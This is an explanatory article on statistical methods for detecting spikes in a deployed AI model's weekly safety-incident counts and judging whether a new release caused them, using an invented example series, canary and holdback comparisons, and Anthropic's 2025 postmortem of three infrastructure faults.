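The developer doesn't know when the rise began, so they add up these ratios from every possible starting week and keep the largest total. This takes very little work. If the best total so far is negative, it is better to drop the past and start again from zero. Dividing by 0.47 puts the sum in units of incidents:

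S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + Y_t − k), where k = (16 − 10) / ln(16/10) = 12.77.

This is the Poisson CUSUM. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues, 2026) calls k the reference value. The sum falls by 2.77 in an average ordinary week and rises by 3.23 in an average week at the higher rate. Levin and Kline's version subtracts the baseline plus half the increase, which would make k 13.

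If the sum is zero at the end of week 30 in the invented series, it rises to 4.2, 10.5, 18.7 and 21.9 over the next four weeks. With a threshold of 12, the alarm comes at the end of week 33.

We can see how often this rule gives false alarms by adding up the likelihood ratios, without the logarithm, for all possible starting weeks. When a new count arrives, the total, R, becomes (1 + R) × ℓ, where ℓ is the likelihood ratio of the new week alone. If nothing has changed, ℓ is 1 on average, so R grows by an average of one a week. The expected value of R at the first alarm therefore equals the expected number of weeks until that alarm, so a rule that waits for R to reach 280 takes at least 280 weeks on average to give a false alarm.

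Tajer and Heydari (2026) prove the same bound in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* for a version of R that includes only recent starting weeks. The CUSUM uses only the largest term in R, so it can't reach a given level sooner than R does. A threshold of 12 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e^(0.47 × 12), or about 280, so the average run length is at least about 280 weeks. A rough approximation gives well over 1,000 weeks.

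A false alarm can still come early when the average wait for one is 280 weeks. Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS*, bound the probability of a false alarm within a fixed period by the number of observations divided by the likelihood ratio at the threshold. For a year of weekly counts, the bound is 52/280, or about 19 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent requires a threshold of 14.8, which the invented spike also passes in week 33. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) derives bounds of this kind and shows that they also apply to tests for temporary changes. They apply because the false-alarm probability depends only on how the counts behave when nothing has changed.

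With a threshold of 12, the average delay is a little over four weeks if the rate rises to 16 and stays there, and about three weeks if it rises to 18.

All these figures assume independent Poisson counts and a known baseline. A baseline estimated from 30 weeks of counts has a standard error of about 0.6, so the true baseline could easily be 11 when the developer thinks it is 10. The guaranteed average run length would then be about 33 weeks instead of 280. Restoring the 280-week guarantee would require a threshold of 19.4, which the sum doesn't reach until week 34.

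Heidema and colleagues simulated charts with estimated baselines and a target average run length of 150. In every setting they tried, 40 to 60 percent of the charts had a true average run length below the target. Earlier researchers had recommended collecting at least 200 baseline observations, nearly four years of weekly counts, but Heidema and colleagues found that even 1,000 gave quite variable results when the baseline was 0.1. Their method raises the threshold enough to meet the target with a chosen probability. They tested it on past reports of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne infection, among international travelers. With some prior knowledge about plausible baselines, it detected nine major outbreaks and gave one false alarm.

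Overdispersion weakens the guarantee more. If ordinary counts are negative binomial with a variance of 25, the guarantee falls to about 8 weeks. Restoring it requires a threshold of about 33, which the invented spike never reaches.

### Telling when the spike has ended

After week 34 the counts return to 10, but the CUSUM falls by only 2.77 a week. It stays above 12 through week 37 and doesn't reach zero until week 42, eight ordinary weeks after the spike. A longer spike, lasting ten weeks at a rate of 18, would lift the CUSUM to about 52, and it would then need about 19 ordinary weeks to return to zero.

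A second chart can look for the return directly. *To Compare Time-Weighted Graphs to Evaluate the Inclination of the Acetabular Component*, a study of hip-replacement surgery, gives the usual pair of charts, in which the upward one looks for a rise above the baseline and the downward one for a fall below it. A fall below the baseline can reveal a broken reporting form. For the end of a spike, however, the downward chart should compare the raised rate of 16 with the ordinary rate of 10. The reference value is the same, but the signs are reversed:

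D_t = max(0, D_(t−1) + 12.77 − Y_t).

The developer starts this chart at zero after the alarm in week 33.

| Week | Incidents | Upward chart | Downward chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 21 | 18.7 | 0 |
| 34 | 16 | 21.9 | 0 |
| 35 | 10 | 19.2 | 2.8 |
| 36 | 10 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| 37 | 10 | 13.6 | 8.3 |
| 38 | 10 | 10.9 | 11.1 |

With a threshold of 8, the downward chart signals a return to normal in week 37. If the rate had stayed at 16, this threshold would take at least 43 weeks on average to give a false all-clear. A threshold of 5 would give the signal a week sooner, but the minimum average time to a false all-clear would drop to about 10 weeks. Even the downward chart can't confirm the end of a spike immediately, because one or two ordinary counts are weak evidence.

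### Catching a spike before it ends

No rule with the same average run length beats the CUSUM by Lorden's criterion. Egea-Roca and colleagues note that Moustakides proved this exactly. But the proof assumes that the rise is permanent, so a late alarm is still useful. If a spike lasts four weeks, an alarm in the tenth week after it began comes too late to prevent any of its incidents.

For temporary changes, the developer should maximize the probability of an alarm before the spike ends, for a given rate of false alarms. A rule with a shorter average delay can do worse by this measure. Suppose one rule always sounds the alarm in the fifth week after a rise, and another does so in the second week 80 percent of the time and in the twentieth week otherwise. The first rule has the shorter average delay, 5 weeks compared with 5.6, but it never catches a four-week spike in time. The second catches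 it 80 percent of the time.

A satellite navigation receiver must warn its user about a distorted signal within a fixed time. Egea-Roca and colleagues used a finite moving average test for this, which adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the last m observations and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov had already studied the test for temporary changes, with drinking-water monitoring as an application. They started with a CUSUM restricted to the last m observations and found that the best version for a shift in the mean of normal data is the plain sum of those observations.

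For Poisson counts with two fixed rates, the test is equally simple. The log-likelihood ratio depends only on the total, so the developer adds up the last four weeks and raises an alarm at, say, 60 incidents or more. An ordinary four-week total is 40 on average and reaches 60 with a probability of 0.0019. Egea-Roca and colleagues show that the probability of a false alarm within n weeks is at most

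1 − (1 − 0.0019)^n,

which is 9 percent for a year. It follows that the average run length is at least about 530 weeks.

In the invented series, the four-week totals from week 31 onward are 47, 56, 67, 73, 66, 57 and 46, if the neighboring weeks all have 10 incidents. The alarm comes in week 33, as with the CUSUM, but the total drops below the threshold in week 36 and is back to 40 in week 38, when the last of the high weeks has left the window.

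This rule catches about 93 percent of four-week spikes at a rate of 18 before they end, and about 71 percent at a rate of 16. The CUSUM with a threshold of 12 catches about 87 percent at a rate of 18 if its sum starts at zero. Much of the difference comes from the choice of thresholds. Lowering the CUSUM's threshold to 10 would remove most of it but cause more false alarms.

The moving average does worse if the spike is shorter than the window. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) warns about this mismatch. A two-week spike at a rate of 18 raises the expected four-week total only to 56, so the rule has a 31 percent chance of detecting the spike before it ends. A two-week window with a threshold of 35 raises that chance to 59 percent, with a similar false-alarm probability per week.

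*Poisson-FOCuS* (Ward, Dilillo and colleagues, 2022) argues for using the CUSUM instead of fixed windows to detect gamma-ray bursts, flashes from distant exploding stars that last from a fraction of a second to a few minutes. The paper shows that for any window length, the developer can choose a raised rate for which the CUSUM signals whenever the window would. The CUSUM also signals for some bursts of other lengths that the window would miss. The paper's algorithm, also called Poisson-FOCuS, runs the CUSUM for every possible raised rate at once, which is equivalent to checking windows of every length.

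This comparison gives both methods the same threshold, but if the CUSUM signals whenever the window does, it must also give at least as many false alarms. Egea-Roca and colleagues hold the false-alarm probability fixed, and their moving average does better than the CUSUM in simulations of satellite signals. The two results are compatible. A developer who knows roughly how long spikes last should use a window of that length. Otherwise, the developer should use a CUSUM or several windows, with thresholds that account for the combined false alarms from all the windows.

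Spikes can also be intermittent. Suppose a faulty feature is active only in alternate weeks, so the rate alternates between 18 and 10. On average, the CUSUM gains 5.2 in a bad week and loses 2.8 in the next, so it takes about seven weeks to pass 12. Any four-week total averages 56 and has a 31 percent chance of reaching 60. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* cites an earlier comparison of the two methods for intermittent changes and for rises that are brief or smaller than expected.

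### The best rule for a fixed window

In a September 2026 paper, Tajer and Heydari look for the best possible rule when an alarm counts as a success only if it comes within the first w observations of a change. Several episodes may occur, each at least w observations long and separated by at least one ordinary observation. The developer doesn't need to know the episodes' dates or exact lengths.

For w = 1, the best rule is the Shewhart test, which compares each observation with a fixed threshold and ignores the past. For longer windows, the rule uses the sum of the likelihood ratios for the last w possible starting dates:

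W_t = ℓ_t + ℓ_t × ℓ_(t−1) + … + ℓ_t × ℓ_(t−1) × … × ℓ_(t−w+1).

The threshold for W also depends on the latest observations. If the current observation is strong evidence of a change, waiting for one more may be worthwhile, because the next decision will also use the current evidence.

This rule is exactly optimal for the probability of success averaged over all possible starting dates, with more weight on dates the monitor is likely to reach without a false alarm. Tajer and Heydari don't claim optimality for the worst starting date when w is 2 or more. The rule requires known distributions and independent observations. Computing the varying threshold is practical for windows of two or perhaps three observations, but the work grows exponentially with w.

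The table gives the rule's lowest success probability among the five starting dates tested, using simulated normal data with w = 2 and a rise of one standard deviation.

| Average run length | New rule | Shewhart test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 | 0.455 | 0.452 | 0.432 |
| About 100 | 0.192 | 0.176 | 0.099 |

The CUSUM and the new rule perform almost equally well when false alarms are frequent. When false alarms are rarer, the CUSUM is half as likely as the new rule to detect a change, because two observations are often not enough to raise it from zero to a high threshold. Even the new rule misses four out of five changes at an average run length of 100.

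A fixed threshold for W is much simpler and performs reasonably well. In a simulation with w = 3 and an average run length near 100, the success probability was 0.687 with a fixed threshold and 0.734 with the varying one. Setting the threshold at 280 guarantees an average run length of at least 280. For the invented series with w = 4, W is 203 in week 32 and about 9,300 in week 33, so the alarm again comes in week 33. A threshold of 200 would have raised it a week earlier but lowered the guaranteed average run length to 200 weeks.

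Tajer and Heydari also show roughly how long a change must last for these rules to work well. A week at a rate of 16 adds 1.52 to the log-likelihood ratio on average, and an average run length of 280 requires a total of ln 280 = 5.6, so the change must last about 3.7 weeks. At a rate of 18, each week adds 2.58, and the change must last about 2.2 weeks. A mild spike that lasts only two weeks will therefore usually end before the evidence is strong enough, whichever rule the developer uses.

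### Guarantees without a distribution

In the argument about R, the Poisson assumption only ensures that each week's likelihood ratio averages 1 when nothing has changed. Other quantities can have this property without that assumption. An e-process is a non-negative running quantity whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, no matter when the analyst stops, so the probability under that hypothesis that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. A developer can check it every day and stop at any time, and this limit still holds.

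An e-process limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. For monitoring without an end date, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new e-process at every observation and combine them into an e-detector, for example by adding them up as in R. At any stopping time, the e-detector's expected value is at most the expected number of observations so far. Raising an alarm when it reaches 280 therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 280, without relying on a large-sample approximation.

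For weekly counts, a simple choice is to multiply by

L_t = 1 + b × (Y_t − 10)

each week, with b between 0 and 0.1. This is like betting a fixed share of one's money on a count above 10. L can't be negative, and its average is at most 1 if the expected count, given the past, is at most 10. The counts can be Poisson, negative binomial or anything else. But if last week's incidents raise this week's expected count above 10, the guarantee fails, so the method doesn't remove the problem of correlation.

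With b = 0.1, the four high weeks multiply the e-process by 1.7, 1.9, 2.1 and 1.6, for a product of 10.9, far below 280. If the rate had stayed at 18, the best single e-process would need about ten weeks to reach 280, while the Poisson CUSUM needs about three to signal. The e-process takes longer because it allows for almost any distribution, including one with many zeros and an occasional count of 200. A developer willing to assume a negative binomial distribution with a known variance can shorten the delay by using its likelihood ratio.

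The developer also has to choose b, or a raised rate in the Poisson case, without knowing the size of the spike. The 2022 review *Sequential change-point detection* explains that a weighted average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. The developer can therefore average several e-detectors designed for different spike sizes and keep the same guarantee. With five equally weighted detectors, the best one needs to reach five times the threshold in the worst case, an increase of ln 5 = 1.6 on the logarithmic scale. Poisson counts at a rate of 18 provide that much evidence in less than a week.

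### What vaccine monitors use

Health agencies monitor approved vaccines and drugs by comparing the number of adverse events with the number expected. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the US Vaccine Safety Datalink adopted sequential probability ratio tests, which factories already used, so that it could test its data every week.

The maximized version, MaxSPRT, doesn't require the analyst to choose the size of the increase. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains the procedure. At each look, the analyst estimates the increase that best fits all the data so far and calculates its log-likelihood ratio against no increase. If the estimate shows a decrease, the analyst sets the log-likelihood ratio to zero. The analyst calculates the critical value from the planned number of looks and the amount of data expected at each,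 to limit the probability of a false signal over the whole period, usually to 5 percent.

If c incidents have occurred and the baseline predicts E, the log-likelihood ratio for Poisson counts is

c × ln(c/E) − (c − E) when c is above E.

Suppose the developer releases a model at the end of week 30 and plans to test weekly until the end of the year. In week 31, c is 17 and E is 10, so the test statistic is 2.0. In week 32, c is 36 and E is 20, so it is 5.2. Even with a crude Bonferroni correction for 22 tests, which sets the critical value at about 4.0, the test signals in week 32, a week before the CUSUM does.

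The developer gains that week by knowing when to start counting. If they had started in week 1, the total at the end of week 34 would be 373 incidents against an expected 340, and the log-likelihood ratio would be only 1.6. MaxSPRT therefore suits a rise that begins at a release better than one that begins months later. The test also has a planned end, after which the developer must start again with a new allowance for false alarms.

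*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes an evaluation of MaxSPRT by Brown and colleagues, who used six years of data on about eight million insured people. MaxSPRT detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and gave no signal for two drugs chosen because they were expected to be safe.

A moving baseline can mislead it, though. In an early trial by the Vaccine Safety Datalink team, an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than the newer kind, although earlier studies had suggested the opposite. The recorded seizure rates turned out to have strong trends over time, probably because data collection had improved.

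Late reports are also a problem because, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, these methods assume that data already tested will not change. If five more incidents from week 31 arrive in week 33, the developer's earlier test used the wrong count, and the planned false-alarm rate no longer strictly applies. Testing less often gives the data time to settle, but it delays the signal. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* used monthly tests. A developer testing at weeks 34, 38 and so on would find the invented spike on the day it ended.

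### Forty charts at once

A developer will rarely watch just one count. Suppose they sort incidents into 40 categories, such as privacy leaks and dangerous medical advice, and each category's chart has a 1 percent probability of a false alarm each week. That gives 40 × 52 × 0.01, or about 21 false alarms a year. If the charts are independent, about a third of weeks will have at least one false alarm. If they are correlated, the yearly average is still 21, but the alarms arrive in groups.

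To average one false alarm a year across all 40 charts, each chart needs an average run length of 40 × 52 = 2,080 weeks. For a Poisson CUSUM with a baseline of 10 and a target of 16, a threshold of 16.3 guarantees this. Raising the threshold from 12 to 16.3 adds a little over a week to the average delay at a rate of 16. The required threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of charts, so adding charts increases the delay only slowly.

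Small counts may be a bigger problem. If the 10 weekly incidents in the invented series are spread evenly over 40 categories, each category has a baseline of 0.25. A fault that adds a few incidents to many categories will be hard to see in any of them, so the developer should also keep a chart of the total. But if all seven extra incidents in week 31 belong to one category, its chart will signal immediately, while the chart of the total is at 4.2.

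Gamma-ray telescopes run far more alarms in parallel. Ward and colleagues report that one telescope's software has 120 trigger criteria and another's has more than 800. Adding criteria often did not find more bursts, but covering more timescales did. Of the 953 bursts that the Fermi telescope's monitor detected in its first four years, 135 triggered it on timescales that an older instrument hadn't covered. This is a reason for developers to watch totals over one, four and perhaps twelve weeks before adding more categories. The satellite system that Ward and colleagues propose also checks each possible burst more carefully before it sends data to Earth, so a false alarm from the first stage does relatively little harm.

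### Proposals and tests for language models

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes this kind of monitoring for deployed models. Each interaction would get a score for a property such as reliability or safety, and a change-point rule would raise an alarm when the scores shift. Xie stresses that interactions depend on one another, because users adapt to earlier answers and the developer updates the model. The paper is a short discussion and does not test the proposal on data. It also cites work by Helm and colleagues on control charts for groups of AI agents, whose behavior may drift too much for a fixed baseline.

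Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, did run experiments, but their monitors watch a single output as the model produces it. A second model scores each step, and the monitor raises an alarm when a score falls below a threshold. They compared this with monitors based on e-processes, using math problems and collections of harmful conversations. The simple threshold was competitive. On the math problems it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while the e-process monitors flagged more of them but much later. (Each average covers only the outputs that the monitor flagged, so some of the difference may come from hard cases that the simple threshold missed.)

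In these experiments, a false alarm means flagging one safe output. The lowest false-alarm rate tested was 5 percent, which would produce about 50,000 false flags in a week with a million conversations. A developer could still look for a rise in the weekly number of flags. If the counts are independent and Poisson, 1,000 extra flags would be more than four standard deviations above the mean. But an increase in the monitor's false-alarm rate from 5 to 5.1 percent would also add 1,000 flags, and this could happen, for instance, because users started asking about different subjects.

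*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method closer to incident counts. It monitors the share of a model's predictions that probably have large errors, using a second model to guess which predictions those are. The alarm sounds when a lower confidence limit for this share, valid at all times simultaneously, exceeds the original share by more than a chosen tolerance. The second model doesn't have to be very good. In the paper's tests it explained less than 30 percent of the variation in errors, but after calibration, usually less than a quarter of the cases it selected were wrong. The method was tested on models that predict quantities such as house prices and bicycle rentals, not on language models. Some of the changes in the data were simulated, and others were natural differences between places or over time.

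The alarm uses the average since deployment, so it is slow to detect a late spike. In the invented series, the average is 10 incidents a week through week 30 and has risen only to 11 by the end of week 34. Restarting the average at each release would keep earlier weeks from diluting a spike that begins with a new version.

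## Whether the new model version caused the spike

Suppose the developer in the invented series released a new model version at the end of week 30. The CUSUM raises an alarm at the end of week 33, and someone proposes restoring the old version. The proposal depends on three claims: that the incident rate rose, that the release raised it, and that restoring the old version would lower it. The tests described so far support only the first. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) lists about fifteen ways people misjudge the effects of new public policies, and remarks that significance tests help with at best one of them.

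A release can also cause a rise in incidents that a rollback won't fix. Users might learn a way around the safeguards from the new version, then find that it works on the old version too. Or the cause might be a system prompt that the developer changed on release day and would keep after a rollback.

### The argument from timing

The usual argument is that the release came first, the spike followed, and so the release caused the spike. It needs three premises:

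- The rise began after users had the new version.
- Without the release, the count would have stayed near 10.
- Of all the things that changed at the release, the model is the one responsible.

The rise may have begun before the release. The scan's best window starts in week 31, but the likelihood ratio favoring that start over week 30 is only about six. If the rise began in week 30, the release came too late to cause it. Late reports and gradual rollouts make the dates even less certain.

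How much the timing supports the second premise depends on how often the developer releases something. If the release caused the spike, the spike should start in the following week. An unrelated spike would start in such a week by coincidence about 8 percent of the time with four releases a year, so the timing multiplies the odds in favor of the release by 13. With 26 releases a year, it only doubles them. A developer who changes something every week learns nothing from the fact that the spike followed a change. A release is still a sensible first suspect, because according to Google's *Canarying Releases*, new software or new settings trigger most of the company's incidents. (Those are mostly failures of ordinary software, not of language models.)

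The third premise requires the developer to consider other causes. Campbell advises listing the plausible ones and looking for evidence on each, without giving up merely because another explanation is possible. Users still on the old version are particularly informative.

| Possible cause | Incidents on the old version in the same weeks | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the new version | No change | Run the same prompts through both versions |
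| Viral prompt | Rise, if the prompt works on both | Look for near-identical prompts |
| Wave of new users | Rise, if new users get either version at random | Count incidents among older accounts |
| Infrastructure fault | Rise, if both versions use the affected servers | Group incidents by server |
| Changed classifier | Rise, if it scores both versions | Rescore saved outputs with the old classifier |

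A viral prompt that works only on the new version would produce the same pattern as a fault in that version, and a rollback would help for as long as the prompt circulates. An infrastructure fault would also produce this pattern if only the new version runs on the affected servers, but a rollback would help only if it moved users to other servers.

Changes in how people count events are easy to overlook because they often happen at the same time as the change being studied. Campbell and Ross mention in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* that recorded suicides in Prussia rose by 20 percent between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the records from local police. Similarly, when a developer releases a new model together with a new safety classifier, the incident count may rise only because the new classifier flags more incidents.

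### Comparing versions in the same week

A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else changed between the two periods. Google warns against relying on it because time is one of the largest sources of change. If a developer releases on a Monday, for example, the comparison may be between a weekend and a working day.

In a canary release, both versions are in use at once, so outside changes can affect both. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) illustrates the advantage with an example from the statistician Abraham Wald. Someone wants to know whether a modified gun is more accurate than the original, but gusts of wind keep changing the chance of a hit. If both guns fire at the same moment, the wind affects them equally, and the one with more hits is probably more accurate.

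The same reasoning works for incidents. Let λ(t) be the incident rate the whole product would have at time t if everyone used the old version. It can change in any way at all. If a share ρ of traffic goes to the new version, and that version has r times the old version's rate, then

- the new version produces incidents at the rate ρ × r × λ(t), and
- the old version produces them at the rate (1 − ρ) × λ(t).

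The probability that the next incident comes from the new version is the first rate divided by the sum of both:

θ = ρr / (ρr + 1 − ρ).

λ(t) has cancelled out. If a newspaper article triples the number of reports about both versions, θ stays the same. The developer doesn't need to estimate the baseline or model its seasons. The formula does assume that r is constant, or at least that r is 1 throughout if the versions are equally safe.

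Lindon and Malek illustrate the practical benefit of this with an experiment in which a streaming company compared two sign-up pages. They first assumed that each page had a constant probability of success. The resulting confidence intervals became inconsistent with one another as the weeks passed, which showed that the probabilities were changing. When they assumed only that the ratio between the two probabilities was constant, the inconsistency disappeared, and they could pick the better page in about one week instead of nine.

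The developer has to keep the two groups' counts separate. In Google's example, a canary with 5 percent of traffic fails on 20 percent of requests. That raises the failure rate of the whole service by only one percentage point, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation. The counts must also cover only the canary period, because a weekly total for a three-day canary would include incidents from before it began.

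### Seven incidents out of forty

A larger product might have 40 incidents in a week, 7 of them from a new version to which the developer has randomly assigned 5 percent of traffic. If both versions have the same incident rate, θ is 0.05 and the expected number of incidents from the new version is 2.

Given the total of 40, the number from the new version follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 40 tosses of a coin that lands heads 5 percent of the time. The probability of 7 or more is

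P(X ≥ 7) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(40−k), with k running from 7 to 40,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k incidents out of 40. This comes to 0.0034. The test is exact, with no approximation for large samples, and the result would be the same whether 40 incidents was a normal week for this product or three times the usual number.

The best estimate of r is (7/33) × (95/5) = 4.0. *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* (Fay, 2022) shows how to convert an exact confidence interval for θ into one for r. The 95 percent interval for r is 1.5 to 9.3, so the new version is probably worse, but it is unclear by how much.

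The result depends on several assumptions:

If users choose their version instead of being assigned one at random, those who pick the new version may be more adventurous and run into more trouble with any model. Faulty software can also spoil a random assignment. Lindon and Malek describe an experiment in which data processing removed some users from one group, depending on their results. They recommend checking whether each version received its intended share of traffic. If the new version is assigned 5% of a million conversations, it should have about 50,000, with a standard deviation of 218. A count of 52,000 would mean that something is wrong with the assignment or the records.

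**Equal use and equal reporting.** The developer can correct for unequal use by replacing ρ with the new version's actual share of use. Unequal reporting is harder to correct. If the product displays a "new model" label, users may report the new version's faults more readily. If they were twice as likely to report them and the versions were equally safe, θ would be 0.095, and the probability of 7 or more incidents would be 0.08. Leaving out the label would avoid this problem.

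**Independent incidents.** Suppose the 40 incidents consist of 20 single reports and 5 batches of four, where each batch comes from one fault in one group. Then the probability of 7 or more is about 0.04, because two batches already make 8. Counting each batch once removes this kind of overdispersion, but same-week comparison doesn't, because it removes only shared changes in the rate.

Google points out that a canary can affect the control group. If the new version overloads a database that both versions use, incidents rise in both groups, and the difference between them understates the new version's effect. Google therefore recommends also checking each group against a fixed standard.

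The probability of 0.0034 is also valid only for a single look at the data. Lindon and Malek provide a test, called an e-process, that the developer can check after every incident. It takes the average probability of the observed split over other values of θ and divides it by the probability under equal rates. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the developer stops the canary when this ratio reaches 20. If the average gives every θ between 0 and 1 equal weight, 7 incidents out of 40 give a ratio of only 9.1, so the canary would continue. If the developer had decided beforehand to look for a fourfold increase, the ratio would be 61, which is enough to stop the canary.

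At Netflix, tests like this can stop a canary automatically. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes such a system, which compares the whole distribution of a measure rather than only its mean. Lindon and Malek report a case in which a canary took less than a second to reveal a bug affecting about 60 percent of devices, because the canary group's share of successful video starts fell below the expected level.

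Safety incidents are much rarer than video starts. In the invented series, the incident rate during the spike was about 1.8 times the baseline. If the new version caused an increase of that size and received 5 percent of traffic, the developer would need about 25 weeks for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With traffic split evenly between the versions, it would still take about five weeks. For a product with 10 incidents a week, a small canary can detect only a very large increase in the rate, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the new version did not raise it.

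### Keeping some users on the old version

After a full rollout, ρ is 1 and so is θ, whatever the value of r. Every incident comes from the new version, even if the two versions are equally safe. The developer can only compare with earlier weeks, so all the rival causes are again possible explanations for the spike.

A holdback avoids this by keeping a small, randomly chosen group on the old version after everyone else has moved. Suppose the developer in the invented series held back 20 percent of users. If the versions were equally safe, about 15 of the 73 incidents in weeks 31 to 34 should come from the holdback. If only 8 did, the number expected at the baseline rate, the p-value would be 0.03. With a 10 percent holdback and 4 incidents, the p-value would be 0.13.

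The holdback group has to stay random, because users who ask to remain on the old version, or whose employers haven't approved the new one, may differ from everyone else. The two groups also need the same classifiers, servers and reporting forms. Users in the holdback group go without the new version's improvements, which may be unacceptable if the release fixes a dangerous fault.

### When the count falls after a rollback

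A developer without a holdback might restore the old version to see whether the count falls, but a fall would not by itself show that the new version caused the spike. A developer who rolls back because of a high count should expect a lower count afterward, even if the new version was not at fault.

Suppose the underlying rate is always 10 incidents a week, and the developer rolls back after any week with at least 17. The weeks that trigger a rollback average 18.0 incidents and the weeks after them average 10, so the rollback appears to cut incidents by 44 percent even though it did nothing. This is regression to the mean, and Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, describes the same mistake in programs for high-risk patients. People with unusually high readings tend to have lower ones the next time, and the drop is wrongly credited to the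 program.

Campbell and Ross studied a well-known example, Connecticut's crackdown on speeding. The state had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955, and in December the governor announced that speeders would lose their licenses. Deaths fell to 284 the next year, and he credited the program with saving forty lives. If deaths were Poisson with the same rate in both years, a fall at least that large would happen about 6 percent of the time, even without allowing for the choice of a record year as the starting point. Campbell and Ross also point out that the fall was less than half as large as the rise the year before, and that the high figure for 1955 plausibly caused the crackdown. Campbell still concluded that the program had some benefit, partly because deaths did not rise in any later year of the series.

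A rollback can appear to end a real spike that was ending anyway. If the developer in the invented series rolled back at the end of week 34, the count would drop from 16 to 10 the next week. The counts in the preceding four weeks are hard to explain by chance, so the rate probably did fall. But it would have fallen without the rollback, because the spike was over. The developer will also overestimate the fall if it measures from the estimated height of the spike, which tends to be too high.

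A staggered rollback can separate these explanations. The developer restores the old version for a random half of users and compares the halves for a week. Incidents should fall only in the restored half if the new version is at fault, and in both halves if the spike ended by itself or was never real. With the invented rates of 18 and 10, the expected counts are 9 and 5, a difference too small to be convincing (p = 0.21). With four times as many incidents, the expected counts would be 36 and 20 (p = 0.02). The drawback is another week of faults for half the users.

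The developer can also roll everyone back and later restore the new version for a few randomly chosen users. If incidents return in that group and not elsewhere, the version is very likely at fault. If they don't return, the incidents may have depended on something temporary, such as a viral prompt that people have stopped using. This test deliberately exposes users to a suspected fault, so it is better suited to minor faults, such as wrong answers about films, than to dangerous ones, such as harmful medical advice.

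Running saved prompts through both versions avoids that exposure and lets the developer collect thousands of comparisons in a day. Google describes a similar method that sends a copy of live traffic to a second system and discards that system's responses. However, saved prompts can't show how users would have reacted to different answers, and they won't reproduce a fault that depends on the servers.

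### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. By the end of the month, the reports were frequent and persistent enough that the company opened an investigation. The investigation found three overlapping faults, none of them in the models.

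| Fault | Began | Models affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Patch, from 4 September |
| Out-of-place characters in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 2 September |
| Most probable next word sometimes dropped | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Rollbacks from 4 September, then new code |

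The routing fault shows why timing can mislead. Anthropic mistakenly sent some ordinary requests to servers it was preparing for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a misrouted request was ten times as likely as any other to produce a complaint. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, a baseline of 10 complaints a week would rise to 10.7, which no test could detect. With 16 percent, it would rise to 24.4. A change-point test would therefore date the problem to 29 August, more than three weeks after the fault began. Reversing that day's traffic change would presumably have removed most of the harm without repairing the fault.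 Anthropic didn't immediately connect the spike in complaints with the traffic change, which had seemed routine.

The complaints were also inconsistent. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Anthropic's standard evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

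The postmortem gives little detail on how engineers found the routing fault, but it says that specific examples from users helped to isolate the problems. The out-of-place characters were a distinctive clue, since the answer to an English question might contain a Thai word. These characters came from a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips.

The dropped words were harder to trace. When engineers rewrote the code that chooses each next word, they removed a workaround that had been hiding a fault in the compiler for the chips. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers eventually wrote a small program that reproduced the fault on the chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors.

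Anthropic first rolled back the code for Haiku 3.5, where it had confirmed the problem. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes a company notice of 9 September that listed the fault as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that Opus 3 was also affected, and it rolled back the code for that model. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there as a precaution. If complaints about Sonnet 4 fell afterward, that would be weak evidence that this fault had caused them, because Anthropic had repaired the other two faults in the same weeks.

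Comparing complaint rates across platforms might have narrowed the search sooner. Two of the faults didn't affect customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and the routing fault barely did, sending fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests on Google's service to the wrong servers. If complaints per request had stayed flat on those services, the models would have been an unlikely cause. Customers choose their platform, so this comparison is weaker than a randomized one, but the difference in exposure was very large.

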